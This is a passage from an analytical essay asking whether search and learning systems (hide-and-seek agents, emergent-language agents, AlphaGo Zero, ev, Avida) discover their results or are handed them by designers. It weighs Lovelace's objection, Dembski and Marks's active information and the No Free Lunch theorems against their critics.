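The result also depended on information available only during training. These agents learn with the help of a critic, a second neural network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Baker and colleagues gave the critic access to the entire environment, including what was hidden from the agent. When they restricted the critic to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past the stage at which seekers use ramps. The finished agents play without the critic, so someone watching a game would not see that it had helped.

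### Whether the agents discovered tool use

Baker and colleagues contrast their game with earlier experiments in which researchers explicitly rewarded agents for using tools. In hide-and-seek, the incentive came from the opponents. Boxes became useful to hiders when seekers got good at chasing, and ramps became useful to seekers when hiders built forts. Hiders also had to take a long series of actions before a fort helped them, and they received no reward during the preparation phase, when they did most of the building.

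An experiment with a different reward supports this view. Baker and colleagues put agents among the same kinds of objects and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. The agents moved the boxes a great deal when the program tracked only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also tracked their orientation and speed. The presence of boxes was not enough to make agents use them consistently. As with novelty search, a person had to decide which differences counted, whereas in hide-and-seek the competition made certain arrangements of boxes useful.

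The designers of the hide-and-seek game chose its objects, including ramps, which have one obvious use in a game about getting past walls. Agents could lock boxes with a single action, and opponents could not unlock them, so the agents did not have to invent a way to fasten boxes together. The preparation phase gave hiders 96 steps to build without interference. Baker and colleagues found that changing seemingly minor details, such as the minimum number of long boxes or the rule that locks belong to a whole team, could drastically increase the amount of training needed. They also acknowledge that the game has a limited set of strategies and would probably never produce more than the six they saw.

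A designer who puts movable walls, ramps and locks into hide-and-seek could predict, without running the simulation, that agents would build forts and use ramps. The researchers apparently reasoned this way, since they had expected defending against ramps to be the last stage. Forts and ramp use are therefore weak candidates for discovery, although the search certainly had to find the detailed movements. Box surfing is a better candidate. The rules that made it possible were all in the code, but the researchers had not realized that they combined to allow it, and were surprised to see it.

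Another surprise came from a game in which hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from seekers. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box when they had finished. This worked because the rules stopped seekers from moving themselves but let others move them. Unlike box surfing, the strategy does not rely on unrealistic physics, so children playing the same game in a gym could copy it.

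It is harder to say what general skill the agents acquired. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with similar objects, and prior training in hide-and-seek helped on three. But on the tasks that involved arranging boxes, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Learning to use boxes to win at hide-and-seek seems to have taught the agents little about using them for anything else.

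### A player that may already know the game

Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) also tried hide-and-seek, but with a very different learner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with extensive prior training. Their paper, *AgentGarten*, describes a system for building simulated worlds, in which a video model turns the simulator's bare geometry into realistic pictures. Their version of the game has one hider and one seeker, and the hider prepares the scene before handing over to the seeker.

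The players saw the world through first-person pictures, without the objects' coordinates, and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the model reviewed its programs and what it had seen in each role, then wrote notes on what had gone wrong. The notes folder started empty, and the model could read a role's notes when it played that role in later rounds.

By the fourth round, after at most 20 games, hiders were building shelters out of panels. By the tenth, after at most 50 games, seekers were using a ramp to cross walls. In 2019, this took about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. Chi and colleagues present the difference in their abstract as a large gain in learning efficiency, but later in the text they warn against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started with random policies and had to learn how objects move, while GPT-6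 Astra already had abstract knowledge of objects, tools and geometry. The 50 games do not include the training that gave it this knowledge.

The model's training data may also have included descriptions of these specific strategies. Baker and colleagues published their strategies, videos and code in 2019, and data drawn from large parts of the web could easily have covered the forts and ramps in this game. Chi and colleagues emphasise general knowledge, which also fits their result, since a person who had never heard of the study might think of putting a ramp against a wall.

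In either case, the idea of using a ramp probably should not count as a discovery here, but the model did have to learn how to carry it out during the games. In one game, a seeker's jump from a ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. No 2019 publication could have specified where to put that particular ramp. The model also needed several rounds of practice, which suggests that the hard part was execution rather than the idea.

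Researchers could separate these possibilities with fairly little work. Before the first game, they could ask the model to list the strategies most likely to work, and then not count anything on that list as a discovery. They could also change what the objects do, so that strategies from 2019 fail and different ones succeed. Inspecting the code and the starting conditions is enough to find out what people supplied to agents that start from random policies, but a pretrained model also starts with what it learned from its training material, which is too large for anyone to read in full.

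### A language with no words to spare

The effect of the rules is easier to see in agents that start with no language. In 2017 several groups reported that such agents had invented languages that people could interpret. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a simulated physical world where they had to cooperate. The agents came to use separate symbols for landmarks, actions and other agents, although no reward depended on correct speech. Mordatch and Abbeel noted that the physical environment affected the structure of the language.

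Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked which conditions such a result requires. They studied compositional language, in which words for simple things combine to describe complex ones, as "red" and "square" do in "red square". In their game, an answerer sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. A questioner can't see the object but knows which two attributes it has to report, such as colour and shape. The questioner says one word, the answerer replies with one word, and they repeat the exchange once. The words have no meaning at the start. Both players get a reward of 1 if the questioner then names both attributes correctly and −10 if it doesn't.

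Kottur and colleagues trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest, under three sets of restrictions. In every case the agents reached perfect scores on the objects they had trained on. Their results on new objects were very different:

| Questioner's words | Answerer's words | Answerer remembers the first exchange | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
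| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Pure guessing would get both attributes right 6.25% of the time (1/4 × 1/4).

When each agent had 64 words, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own code, a pair of words such as 14 and 31. This works perfectly for objects seen in training, but a new object has no code. Kottur and colleagues then cut the questioner's vocabulary to 3 words, to match the number of attributes, and the answerer's to 12, to match the number of possible values. The agents still did not develop a separate word for each value. The questioner used its first word to announce the whole task, and the answerer replied with pairs of words in which the second meant nothing without the first.

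A compositional language appeared only when the answerer had four words and no memory of the first exchange. One question word meant colour, another shape and another style, and each reply named a value of the attribute asked about. The remaining errors came mostly from the answerer, which sometimes misdescribed objects it had not seen before.

The small vocabulary left little choice about what the replies could encode. Two replies, each from a vocabulary of four, can form 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. A task about colour and shape also has 16 possible solutions, so each solution gets exactly one combination. If the replies also varied with style, there would be too few combinations.

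If the questioner chooses both its words in advance, they must be different, because an answerer without memory would respond to a repeated word in the same way. Three words make three such pairs, and each of the three combinations of two attributes needs its own pair, so every word is used in two kinds of task. A word used to ask for colour and shape, and also for colour and style, must be a question about colour. Under these conditions, a perfect score on all 64 objects requires a compositional language.

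The meaning of each word was still left to the search. There are 3! ways to assign the question words and 4! ways to assign the replies for each attribute, so there are 6 × 24 × 24 × 24 = 82,944 possible versions, which differ only in their labels. The agents picked one without being told to, but the restrictions had practically determined its structure. Compositionality here is therefore much closer to something the designers specified than the forts in hide-and-seek are, even though neither appears in the reward.

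Kottur and colleagues openly present the restrictions as a way to coax agents towards human-like language, and their main point is that such language does not appear by itself. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the mechanism, because the test used only 12 randomly chosen objects, according to *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), a follow-up that criticises this evaluation. A different set of objects could have given noticeably different figures, though the gap between 25.6% and 74.4% is large.

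### What AlphaGo Zero had to begin with

A similar dispute concerns the best-known claim that a system learned without human help. The first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which found joseki that professionals now study, learned from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper on the system, describes it as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi this way.

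Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the slate was far from blank. He treats what a system can do as the product of four things: its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. DeepMind's programmers, he points out, had supplied a good deal more:

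| Built in | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The rules and the structure of the board | Which moves are legal, what they lead to and who wins |
| Monte Carlo tree search | A method of exploring moves and countermoves and keeping statistics on how they turn out |
| Convolution | A neural network design that recognises a pattern wherever it occurs on the board |
| Use of symmetry | Treating rotated and mirrored positions as equivalent |

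A Go board can be rotated and reflected into eight equivalent orientations, so whatever the system learns about one position can apply to seven others. Chess doesn't have this symmetry, since pawns move in only one direction, and AlphaZero played it without this aid. Marcus takes this difference as a sign that people were fitting the system's design to the game. He adds that most of the 17 researchers knew Go well, and one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

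Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. The Atari system received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, but it had no rules, no game-specific representation and no tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have mastered Go without changes, and he infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure that the Atari system lacked.

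That inference is reasonable, but an ablation would be stronger evidence, because the two systems differed in many ways and Marcus had no result for the Atari system on Go. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it, failed and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence. He was more careful about the general lesson, conceding that nobody had systematically studied which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems.

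DeepMind and Marcus are partly arguing about different claims. DeepMind wrote that the system had no human examples and no knowledge of Go "beyond basic rules". Nothing on Marcus's list contradicts the lack of examples, but the list does undermine the paper's title, because choosing tree search and a suitable network takes knowledge that people gained from decades of work on game-playing programs. Still, nothing on the list specifies a joseki. A person can know the rules and symmetry of Go without knowing which openings are good, and tree search also works on games that have no joseki. The built-in machinery explains how a search could find strong openings in 40 days, but the openings themselves came from the games the system played.

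MuZero, a later DeepMind system, provides a partial test of how much AlphaZero depended on being given the rules. AlphaZero used the rules of the game to calculate where each imagined move would lead. MuZero instead planned with a learned model that predicted the consequences relevant to choosing a move. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned Atari games. Looking ahead therefore did not require the rules, although MuZero still practised in games that enforced them and received a list of legal moves for the actual position on the board.

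MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network, so we can't tell from its success whether a system could do without them. Marcus had also predicted that a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of the earlier systems. MuZero's designers did have to add machinery for learning a model. But this replaced specific information about each game with a general way of acquiring it, so part of the answer that had been specified was now left to the search.

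## The argument that the designer put the answer in

Marcus based his case about AlphaGo Zero on particular things that people had built into it. Either of two broader arguments, if sound, would show that people supply the answer in every search. One starts from the fact that computers follow instructions, and the other from a theorem about how well searches perform on average.

### Lovelace's objection

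In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered her remark as one of several objections to the idea that machines can think.

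Applied to a search, her remark becomes an argument with three premises:

1. A program's output follows from its instructions and inputs.
2. The designers wrote the instructions and chose the inputs.
3. Anyone who supplies the premises of a conclusion has also supplied the conclusion.

It would follow that the designers supplied the output.

Nobody disputes that ordinary computers follow their instructions. If an engineer took a search's random numbers from a physical source, such as radioactive decay, the output would no longer follow from the code alone. But this would hardly strengthen the case that the search designed a gait, because nobody would attribute the design to the decay.

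Designers rarely write all the instructions themselves. They use simulators, games and tests made by other people, as OpenAI did with the score in the game CoastRunners. A supporter of the argument can reply that people still put the answer in, even if some of them were not the designers.

The argument's weak point is its claim that supplying premises means supplying their conclusions. Turing rejects a closely related assumption, that a person who learns a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. He considers this assumption useful but false, and thinks it makes people undervalue the work of drawing out consequences. He writes that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do.

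Mathematicians make the same distinction when they credit a theorem to the person who proved it and not to whoever wrote down the axioms, even though the theorem follows from the axioms. Marin Mersenne knew the definition of a prime, which determines whether any given number is prime, but in 1644 he wrongly listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as one. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. It would be strange to credit Mersenne with those factors because he knew the definition.

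The result of every calculation is fixed from the start, so it doesn't help a supporter of the argument to answer that the factors were fixed too. The argument also casts doubt on human originality. Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from what their teachers taught them.

The argument also applies equally to cases that clearly differ. Both the weasel line and box surfing follow from code that people wrote, but a person reading the code could find only the weasel line in it.

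Turing's reply removes a general reason for denying that searches discover things, but each claim of discovery still needs its own argument. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers and display a product that its maker never knew, and few people would call that a discovery.

### Measuring help in bits

Supporters of the second argument accept that designers may not know what a search will find. They hold that people must still have supplied the information that led the search there, and they try to measure it. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose three measures. All three start from a target, the set of solutions that count as a success, and use a base-2 logarithm to convert the probability of hitting it into bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

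They illustrate the measures with a lock that has five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. A person who knows nothing about the combination and gets eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000 of opening it. If the person learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125.

| Measure | Formula | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous information, the difficulty for blind sampling | −log₂ *p* | 13.6 bits |
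| Exogenous information, the difficulty left for the actual search | −log₂ *q* | 8.6 bits |
| Active information, the difference between them | I₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*) | 5.0 bits |

*p* is the probability that blind sampling succeeds, and *q* is the probability that the actual search succeeds. The hint that the digits are even makes success 32 (2⁵) times as likely. A wrong hint makes active information negative. If the digits are all odd, someone who believes the hint will never open the lock.

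In the weasel program, the target is one of 27²⁸ possible strings, so the endogenous information for a single random guess is 28 × log₂ 27 = 28 × 4.755, or about 133 bits. If the program runs long enough that success is nearly certain, *q* is close to 1 and the exogenous information is close to zero, so the active information is also about 133 bits. Dembski and Marks analyse a version that locks correct letters in place, but the figure is the same without locking as long as success is nearly certain.

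They attribute the program's success to its knowledge of partial solutions, which agrees with a plain reading of the code.

### What the number is compared with

The figure of 133 bits compares the weasel program with one random guess. Dembski and Marks liken active information to decibels, which also measure something relative to a reference level, and they note that other baselines are possible. The choice makes a large difference:

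| Baseline for the weasel program | Active information |
|---|---|
| One random string of 27 symbols | 133 bits |
| 10,000 random strings of 27 symbols | 120 bits |
| One random string with the letter frequencies of English | about 113 bits |
| One random string of the 95 characters on a keyboard | 184 bits |
| Another search that scores strings letter by letter | about 0 bits |

The baseline of 10,000 strings is arguably fairer than a single guess, because the program also makes many attempts. The simplified version of the program, which changes one character per copy, has a more than 99.99% chance of finding the line within 10,000 copies. Giving blind sampling the same number of attempts reduces its difficulty by log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

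The figure for English letters uses an estimate that Dembski and Marks cite. Knowing how often each letter occurs in English saves about 0.71 bits per character, or 20 bits for a typical phrase of this length.

Adding lower-case letters, digits and punctuation raises the figure to 28 × log₂ 95 = 184 bits. The program would take longer to find the same line but would still almost certainly find it. Its author would have given it the same kind of help as before, a count of correct characters, so the extra 51 bits come from a larger set of wrong answers.

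Measuring active information also requires choosing a target, which is easy for the weasel program but not for a search whose result nobody specified. If the target is the exact gait that a Walker2d figure learned, blind sampling has almost no chance of hitting it, and active information is very large. If any forward movement counts, blind sampling may succeed quite often, and active information is small. The search and its result are the same in both cases, so a number of bits means little unless the target and baseline are stated.

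### No free lunch

Dembski and Marks argue that a search cannot produce its advantage over blind sampling by itself. They rely on a theorem that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any way of assigning a score to every candidate. A search examines candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the scores found so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all searches have the same average performance. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores found.

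A case with three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, is small enough to check by hand. The candidates a, b and c are arranged in a row, and their scores can be assigned in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, each of which is a separate problem. The aim is to find a 1 in as few tries as possible. A fixed search always examines a, then b, then c. An adaptive search starts with c, then examines its neighbour b if c scores 1 and jumps to a if c scores 0.

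| Scores of a, b, c | Fixed search: scores in order found | Tries to find a 1 | Adaptive search: scores in order found | Tries to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
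| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Across the eight problems, each search produces each of the eight possible sequences of scores exactly once. Each therefore finds a 1 on the first try in four problems, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the remaining one. The tries needed to find a 1 add up to 11 for both searches. The fixed search is faster by one try on each of three problems, while the adaptive search saves a total of three tries on two others.

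*Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2007) gives a short proof that also explains the result. Counting every problem equally is the same as choosing each candidate's score independently at random. With two scores, this means tossing a fair coin once for each of a, b and c. Whichever candidate a search examines next has a one-half chance of scoring 1, regardless of earlier scores, so the search cannot use those scores to choose better candidates.

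Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck face down on a table. No method of turning over cards finds the ace faster on average than any other. He thinks this example captures nearly everything in the theorem, and that people, including Wolpert and Macready, have overstated the theorem's importance.

The theorem doesn't imply that every search is slow. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), a Panda's Thumb blog post, quotes the computer scientist Tom English making this point in 1996. If one candidate in a hundred is good enough, 459 random tries have a 99% chance of finding one. Random sampling is hopeless only when acceptable solutions are extremely rare, as the weasel line is.

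The equal weighting of problems matters much more. Suppose neighbouring candidates tend to have similar scores, and this rules out the two problems in which b differs from both its neighbours (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1). The fixed search then takes a total of 8 tries on the remaining problems, and the adaptive search takes 7. The adaptive search does better because, after a 0 at one end of the row, it jumps to the other end, where a 1 is now more likely than in the middle. Its designer needs to know only that neighbours tend to have similar scores, not where any 1 is.

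Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all searches have the same average on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores of any problem in the set always produces a problem in the set. The smaller set of six problems does not meet this condition, because shuffling 1, 0, 0 can produce 0, 1, 0, which is not in the set. They think the kinds of problem people deal with in practice are unlikely to meet it.

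Real problems differ from the uniform average, but that alone does not favour any particular search. Wolpert (2020) stresses this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, but also stresses that the theorems do not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. If neighbours tended to have opposite scores, the adaptive search could do worse than the fixed one. Wolpert agrees with Dembski and Marks that good performance requires a match between the search and the problems it is applied to.

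### Conservation of information

In the 2009 paper, Dembski and Marks write that the match comes from the programmer, who supplies the problem-specific information. They conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of novel information, and they ask researchers to report both the difficulty of a problem and the active information in their search.

Dembski and Marks argue in *The Search for a Search* that searching for a good search only moves the difficulty to a higher level. They generalized the claim in a later paper with Winston Ewert, and *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) explains the general version. This version treats a search as only a list of probabilities, one for each possible result. Averaged over all such lists, the probability of hitting the target is *p*, the same as for blind sampling.

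So at most a fraction *p*/*q* of searches can have a success probability of *q* or more, since a larger fraction would push the average above *p*. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is one half, at most two searches in a million are that good. Hitting on one by random choice therefore corresponds to at least 18.9 bits of information, and the active information of a search that succeeds half the time is also 18.9 bits. Choosing a good search blindly takes at least as much information as the search provides. Dembski, Marks and Ewert call results of this kind conservation of information.

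The claim is part of a dispute about biology. Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent cause and could not have arisen through natural laws alone. Most biologists reject this view. The 2009 paper is about computer searches and makes no explicit case for a designer of life, but Dembski (2009) presented it as support for intelligent design in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*. He still applies the idea to the origin of life. The notes to his podcast interview with ID The Future, *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), describe the idea as a law that search redistributes existing information and never creates it from nothing.

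The mathematics can be correct whether or not intelligent design is true. In their follow-up, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein and English, both critics of intelligent design, accept the theorems but dispute the conclusions drawn from them.

### ev and Avida

Dembski, Marks and their colleagues applied their measures to programs that researchers had used to study evolution. One was ev, which the biologist Thomas Schneider wrote to investigate how genetic control systems gain information. In a cell, proteins that switch genes on and off must recognise particular places on the DNA, called binding sites. Each organism in ev has a string of DNA letters that encodes a recogniser and contains 16 sites where the recogniser should bind.

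The program counts how often each organism's recogniser misses a site or binds in the wrong place, and replaces the organisms that make the most mistakes with copies of those that make the fewest. The recogniser and the sites both start as random letters, and they evolve together until the mistakes disappear. Schneider measured information by how similar the letters at the 16 sites had become. Picking out 16 sites among 256 positions takes log₂(256/16) = 4 bits per site, and the evolved pattern contained about that much.

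Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A vivisection of the ev computer organism*, credit this success to two things that Schneider supplied. One is a Hamming oracle, which reports how many places in a candidate differ from the correct answer. The other is the recogniser's perceptron structure, which adds up a weight for each letter it reads and binds if the total is high enough. They argue that this structure predisposes the search towards its target. They also found that a simple hill-climbing program used the same resources more efficiently than ev's evolutionary algorithm. A summary of their paper, *BIO-Complexity Publishes Article Answering Critics Who Promote Tom Schneider's "ev" Simulation*, also credits the number of attempts and the mutation rate, which has to be within a workable range.

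Montañez and colleagues describe ev as a program that researchers had used to claim that blind, unguided search can generate new information. Schneider replied that his original paper made no such claim. He pointed out that evolution involves selection as well as replication with variation. Random mutation has no direction, but selection favours organisms that make fewer mistakes.

Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "information". Schneider's four bits measure a pattern in the DNA at each site that was absent at the start and present at the end. Active information measures how much the count of mistakes and the other ingredients improve the odds of reaching an error-free organism. Both measurements can be correct, because the count can help the pattern grow. The hill climber's efficiency matters little here, since Schneider was modelling evolution and did not need the fastest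 search.

Schneider specified where the sites were, so ev didn't discover their positions. He didn't specify the letters at the sites or the weights in the recogniser. Many combinations of letters and weights would work, because a change in the recogniser can compensate for a change in the sites. ev therefore received much less of its answer than the weasel program did, although both depend on a count of errors.

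Ewert, Dembski and Marks similarly argued that Avida finds programs built from NAND operations by using problem-specific information, and uses it rather inefficiently. In 2014 Ewert published a critique of several models of evolution. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a hostile response on The Panda's Thumb, called the critique another attempt to discredit research showing that structures with interdependent parts can evolve.

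The critics are right that Avida depends on its rewards, but Lenski and colleagues had already shown this with their ablation in 2003. Their results also provide a better baseline for measuring active information than random typing does. The success rate for EQU was 46% with all nine rewards and probably no more than about 6% with a reward for EQU alone, so the rewards for simpler functions contributed at least log₂(0.46/0.06), or about 3 bits. We can't calculate an upper limit from these results, because the true success rate without the simpler rewards could be zero.

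Leaving out the rewards for only one or two simpler functions led to a loss of about 0.4 bits, which could be due to chance. Both comparisons keep the ancestor, the instructions and the mutation process the same, so the difference in bits measures only the effect of the rewards. It does not include the effect of having NAND in Avida's instruction set or of starting with an ancestor that could copy itself. Measuring those effects would require further ablations.

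Dembski and Marks call this kind of help stair-step search, and they point out that a step can hurt the search more than it helps. In one of their examples, a search for a 36-character phrase first finds a short phrase, then a second one, and uses the letter frequencies of each to guess the next. This gives 29 bits of active information, but skipping the second phrase gives 50. A designer who adds intermediate rewards can therefore make a search worse, and can find out whether they helped only by testing them.

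### Landscapes made by ordinary physics

The argument has to go further to apply to nature, where no programmer chose a reward. Häggström examines the version in Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape. Each possible DNA sequence is a location, its neighbours are the sequences one mutation away, and its height is the fitness of an organism with that sequence. Dembski argued that blind sampling could never find a sequence for a complex animal and that, by the theorem, evolution does no better on average. He concluded that if evolution succeeds anyway, something must have matched it to its landscape in advance, and he took that something to be an intelligence.

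Häggström accepts that evolution would almost certainly fail on a fitness landscape drawn at random from all possible ones, but he objects that real landscapes look nothing like that. On a random landscape, the fitness of each sequence is independent of the fitness of every other. Changing one letter in a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters, which would almost never produce a living organism. Mutations are common enough in people that none of us would be alive if real landscapes were like this.

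In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering. Clustering helps evolution because evolution mostly tries small changes to organisms that already work. This answers Wolpert's warning that unequal probabilities alone are not enough, because Häggström identifies the structure and explains why this kind of search benefits from it. He sees nothing mysterious in clustering, which he regards as one case of a general tendency for like causes to have like consequences.

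Felsenstein and English offer a physical explanation. Long-range interactions are weak under the ordinary laws of physics, so a change in one part of an organism usually doesn't alter the effect of every other part. Two harmful mutations will often be worse together than either one alone, and two helpful ones will often be better. On a random landscape, knowing the effect of each mutation alone would not help predict their combined effect.

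They also object to the set of searches that Dembski, Marks and Ewert average over. It includes processes that ignore fitness and others that move towards the least fit organisms. Anything that reproduces and has differences in fitness already belongs to a tiny and unusually successful part of that set.

To show the degree of success, they imagine a simple climber on a landscape of DNA sequences 1,000 letters long. Each sequence has 3,000 neighbours, because each letter can change to three others. The climber starts at a random sequence and moves to the fittest neighbour if that is an improvement. If it starts on the highest peak or next to it, it will be on the peak after one step, so its chance of success is 3,001 times that of a single random draw. This holds on every landscape, even a completely random one, provided no two sequences have the same fitness.

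This part of their reply is weaker than it looks. The climber examined 3,001 sequences to make its move, and a blind search that kept the best of 3,001 different sequences would have the same chance of finding the peak. Felsenstein and English use their opponents' definition, which compares results without counting attempts. But the No Free Lunch theorem applies to searches that make the same number of attempts, and by that standard the climber has no advantage on a random landscape. English also simulated climbers on random landscapes and found that they typically stopped at peaks higher than 99.98% of all sequences. A blind search that kept the best of several thousand sequences would do about as well.

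The case for smooth landscapes is much stronger. If the landscape has no lesser peaks to get stuck on, Felsenstein and English calculate that about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points lead to the highest peak within 49 moves. The climber examines fewer than 150,000 sequences on the way, so the number of attempts explains almost none of this advantage. Real landscapes are less smooth, but evolution doesn't need to find the highest peak. A species can flourish if its organisms are fit enough, so the target is far larger than a single best genome.

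### From a suitable landscape to an intelligent source

The mathematics shows that a search needs a suitable landscape to do much better than blind sampling. Dembski infers that an intelligence must have supplied the landscape. His inference requires the further premise that, without an intelligence, every landscape or every search would have been equally likely.

Dembski and Marks justify equal probabilities with a principle, going back to the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, that people with no prior knowledge should treat all possibilities as equally probable. This is a rule about what to assume in ignorance, and it doesn't describe how nature produces landscapes. Häggström notes that nobody has proposed a physical mechanism that would make all landscapes equally probable, and that uniform distributions are rarely good models of physical or biological systems.

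Dembski can still ask why the laws of physics produce smooth landscapes. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who is outside the intelligent design movement, asked in 2000 where the good landscapes came from, and Dembski took up the idea from him. Felsenstein and English reply that anyone who wants to argue that a designer chose the laws of physics should take it up with cosmologists, because biologists study what evolution does under the laws that exist. Their reply doesn't answer the question, but moving the dispute to the laws of physics concedes that ordinary evolution works once those laws are in place. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) makes the same point about Dembski and Marks's paper. If a designer supplied smooth landscapes in advance, natural selection could produce the organisms, and the designer would not have designed them individually.

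For computer searches, the inference to an intelligent source is much less controversial, because people do choose the reward and the environment. But we cannot tell from the active information whether they also chose the answer. Dembski and Marks themselves note that someone can open a lock with better than average success by knowing something about the combination or by knowing something about how the lock works, for example from listening to its tumblers.

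Suppose one person has the combination to a five-wheel lock on a piece of paper, and another opens the same lock by turning each wheel until it clicks. Both are nearly certain to succeed, so compared with one random guess, both have log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, of active information. But the second person had to find the combination, trying up to ten digits on each wheel. The clicks come from the way the lock works, so nobody had to intend them as a hint.

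The weasel program contains the phrase it is searching for, while the speed reward in Walker2d only measures progress. An engineer who chose that reward must have known, or hoped, that small improvements in speed would lead to walking. This knowledge about the problem does help the search, but a person can have it without knowing the joint movements that the search will find.

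## Surprise and emergence as signs of discovery

Active information cannot show whether designers chose an answer or only a good way to search for one. People who credit a result to the search often point to simpler evidence, that the result surprised the designers. Surprise is some evidence of discovery, because someone who writes an answer into a program normally expects to get it back. But designers are sometimes surprised by a result they specified, and they sometimes expect one that they left unspecified.

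### What a designer's surprise is worth

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a significant departure from expectations, which can come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers are surprised by 5% of the results they specify in a search and 50% of the results they leave open. A surprise then multiplies the odds that a result was unspecified by ten (50/5), and a lack of surprise multiplies them by about a half (50/95). On these numbers, surprise is fairly good evidence that a result was unspecified, and its absence is weak evidence that the result was specified, but reading the specification would be better than relying on either.

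The 5% is above zero because people don't foresee everything their rules imply. Some of the swimming creatures that Peter Krcah evolved had small, carefully placed body parts with no obvious function, such as a fin on the back. Lehman and colleagues trace the fin to a large block that appeared early in the creature's evolution. No mutation in Krcah's program could remove a body part, so when the block began to interfere with swimming, evolution shrank it to the smallest allowed size and moved it out of the way. The rule about mutations guaranteed that useless parts would stay on the body in some form, even though nobody had specified a fin.

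Surprise is also subjective, so two people watching the same run can disagree about whether it was surprising. Hindsight bias makes the disagreement worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A reader who has just learned why the fin was there may feel that Krcah should have expected it. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this bias, and they trust experimenters to report their own surprise. That trust seems reasonable for notes made at the time, but it is less safe for stories told years later in response to a call for surprising stories.

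### Why designers may have to run the program

Although a program is a list of unambiguous instructions, Lehman and colleagues argue that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They cite a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936.

The proof concerns whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could read any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program would stop. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the checker reports that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker reports. The checker is therefore wrong in this case, so no such checker can exist.

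This rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and it has little direct bearing on a search with a stopping rule, because we already know that such a search will stop. A person could predict the search's result by working through every step on paper, but that amounts to running it.

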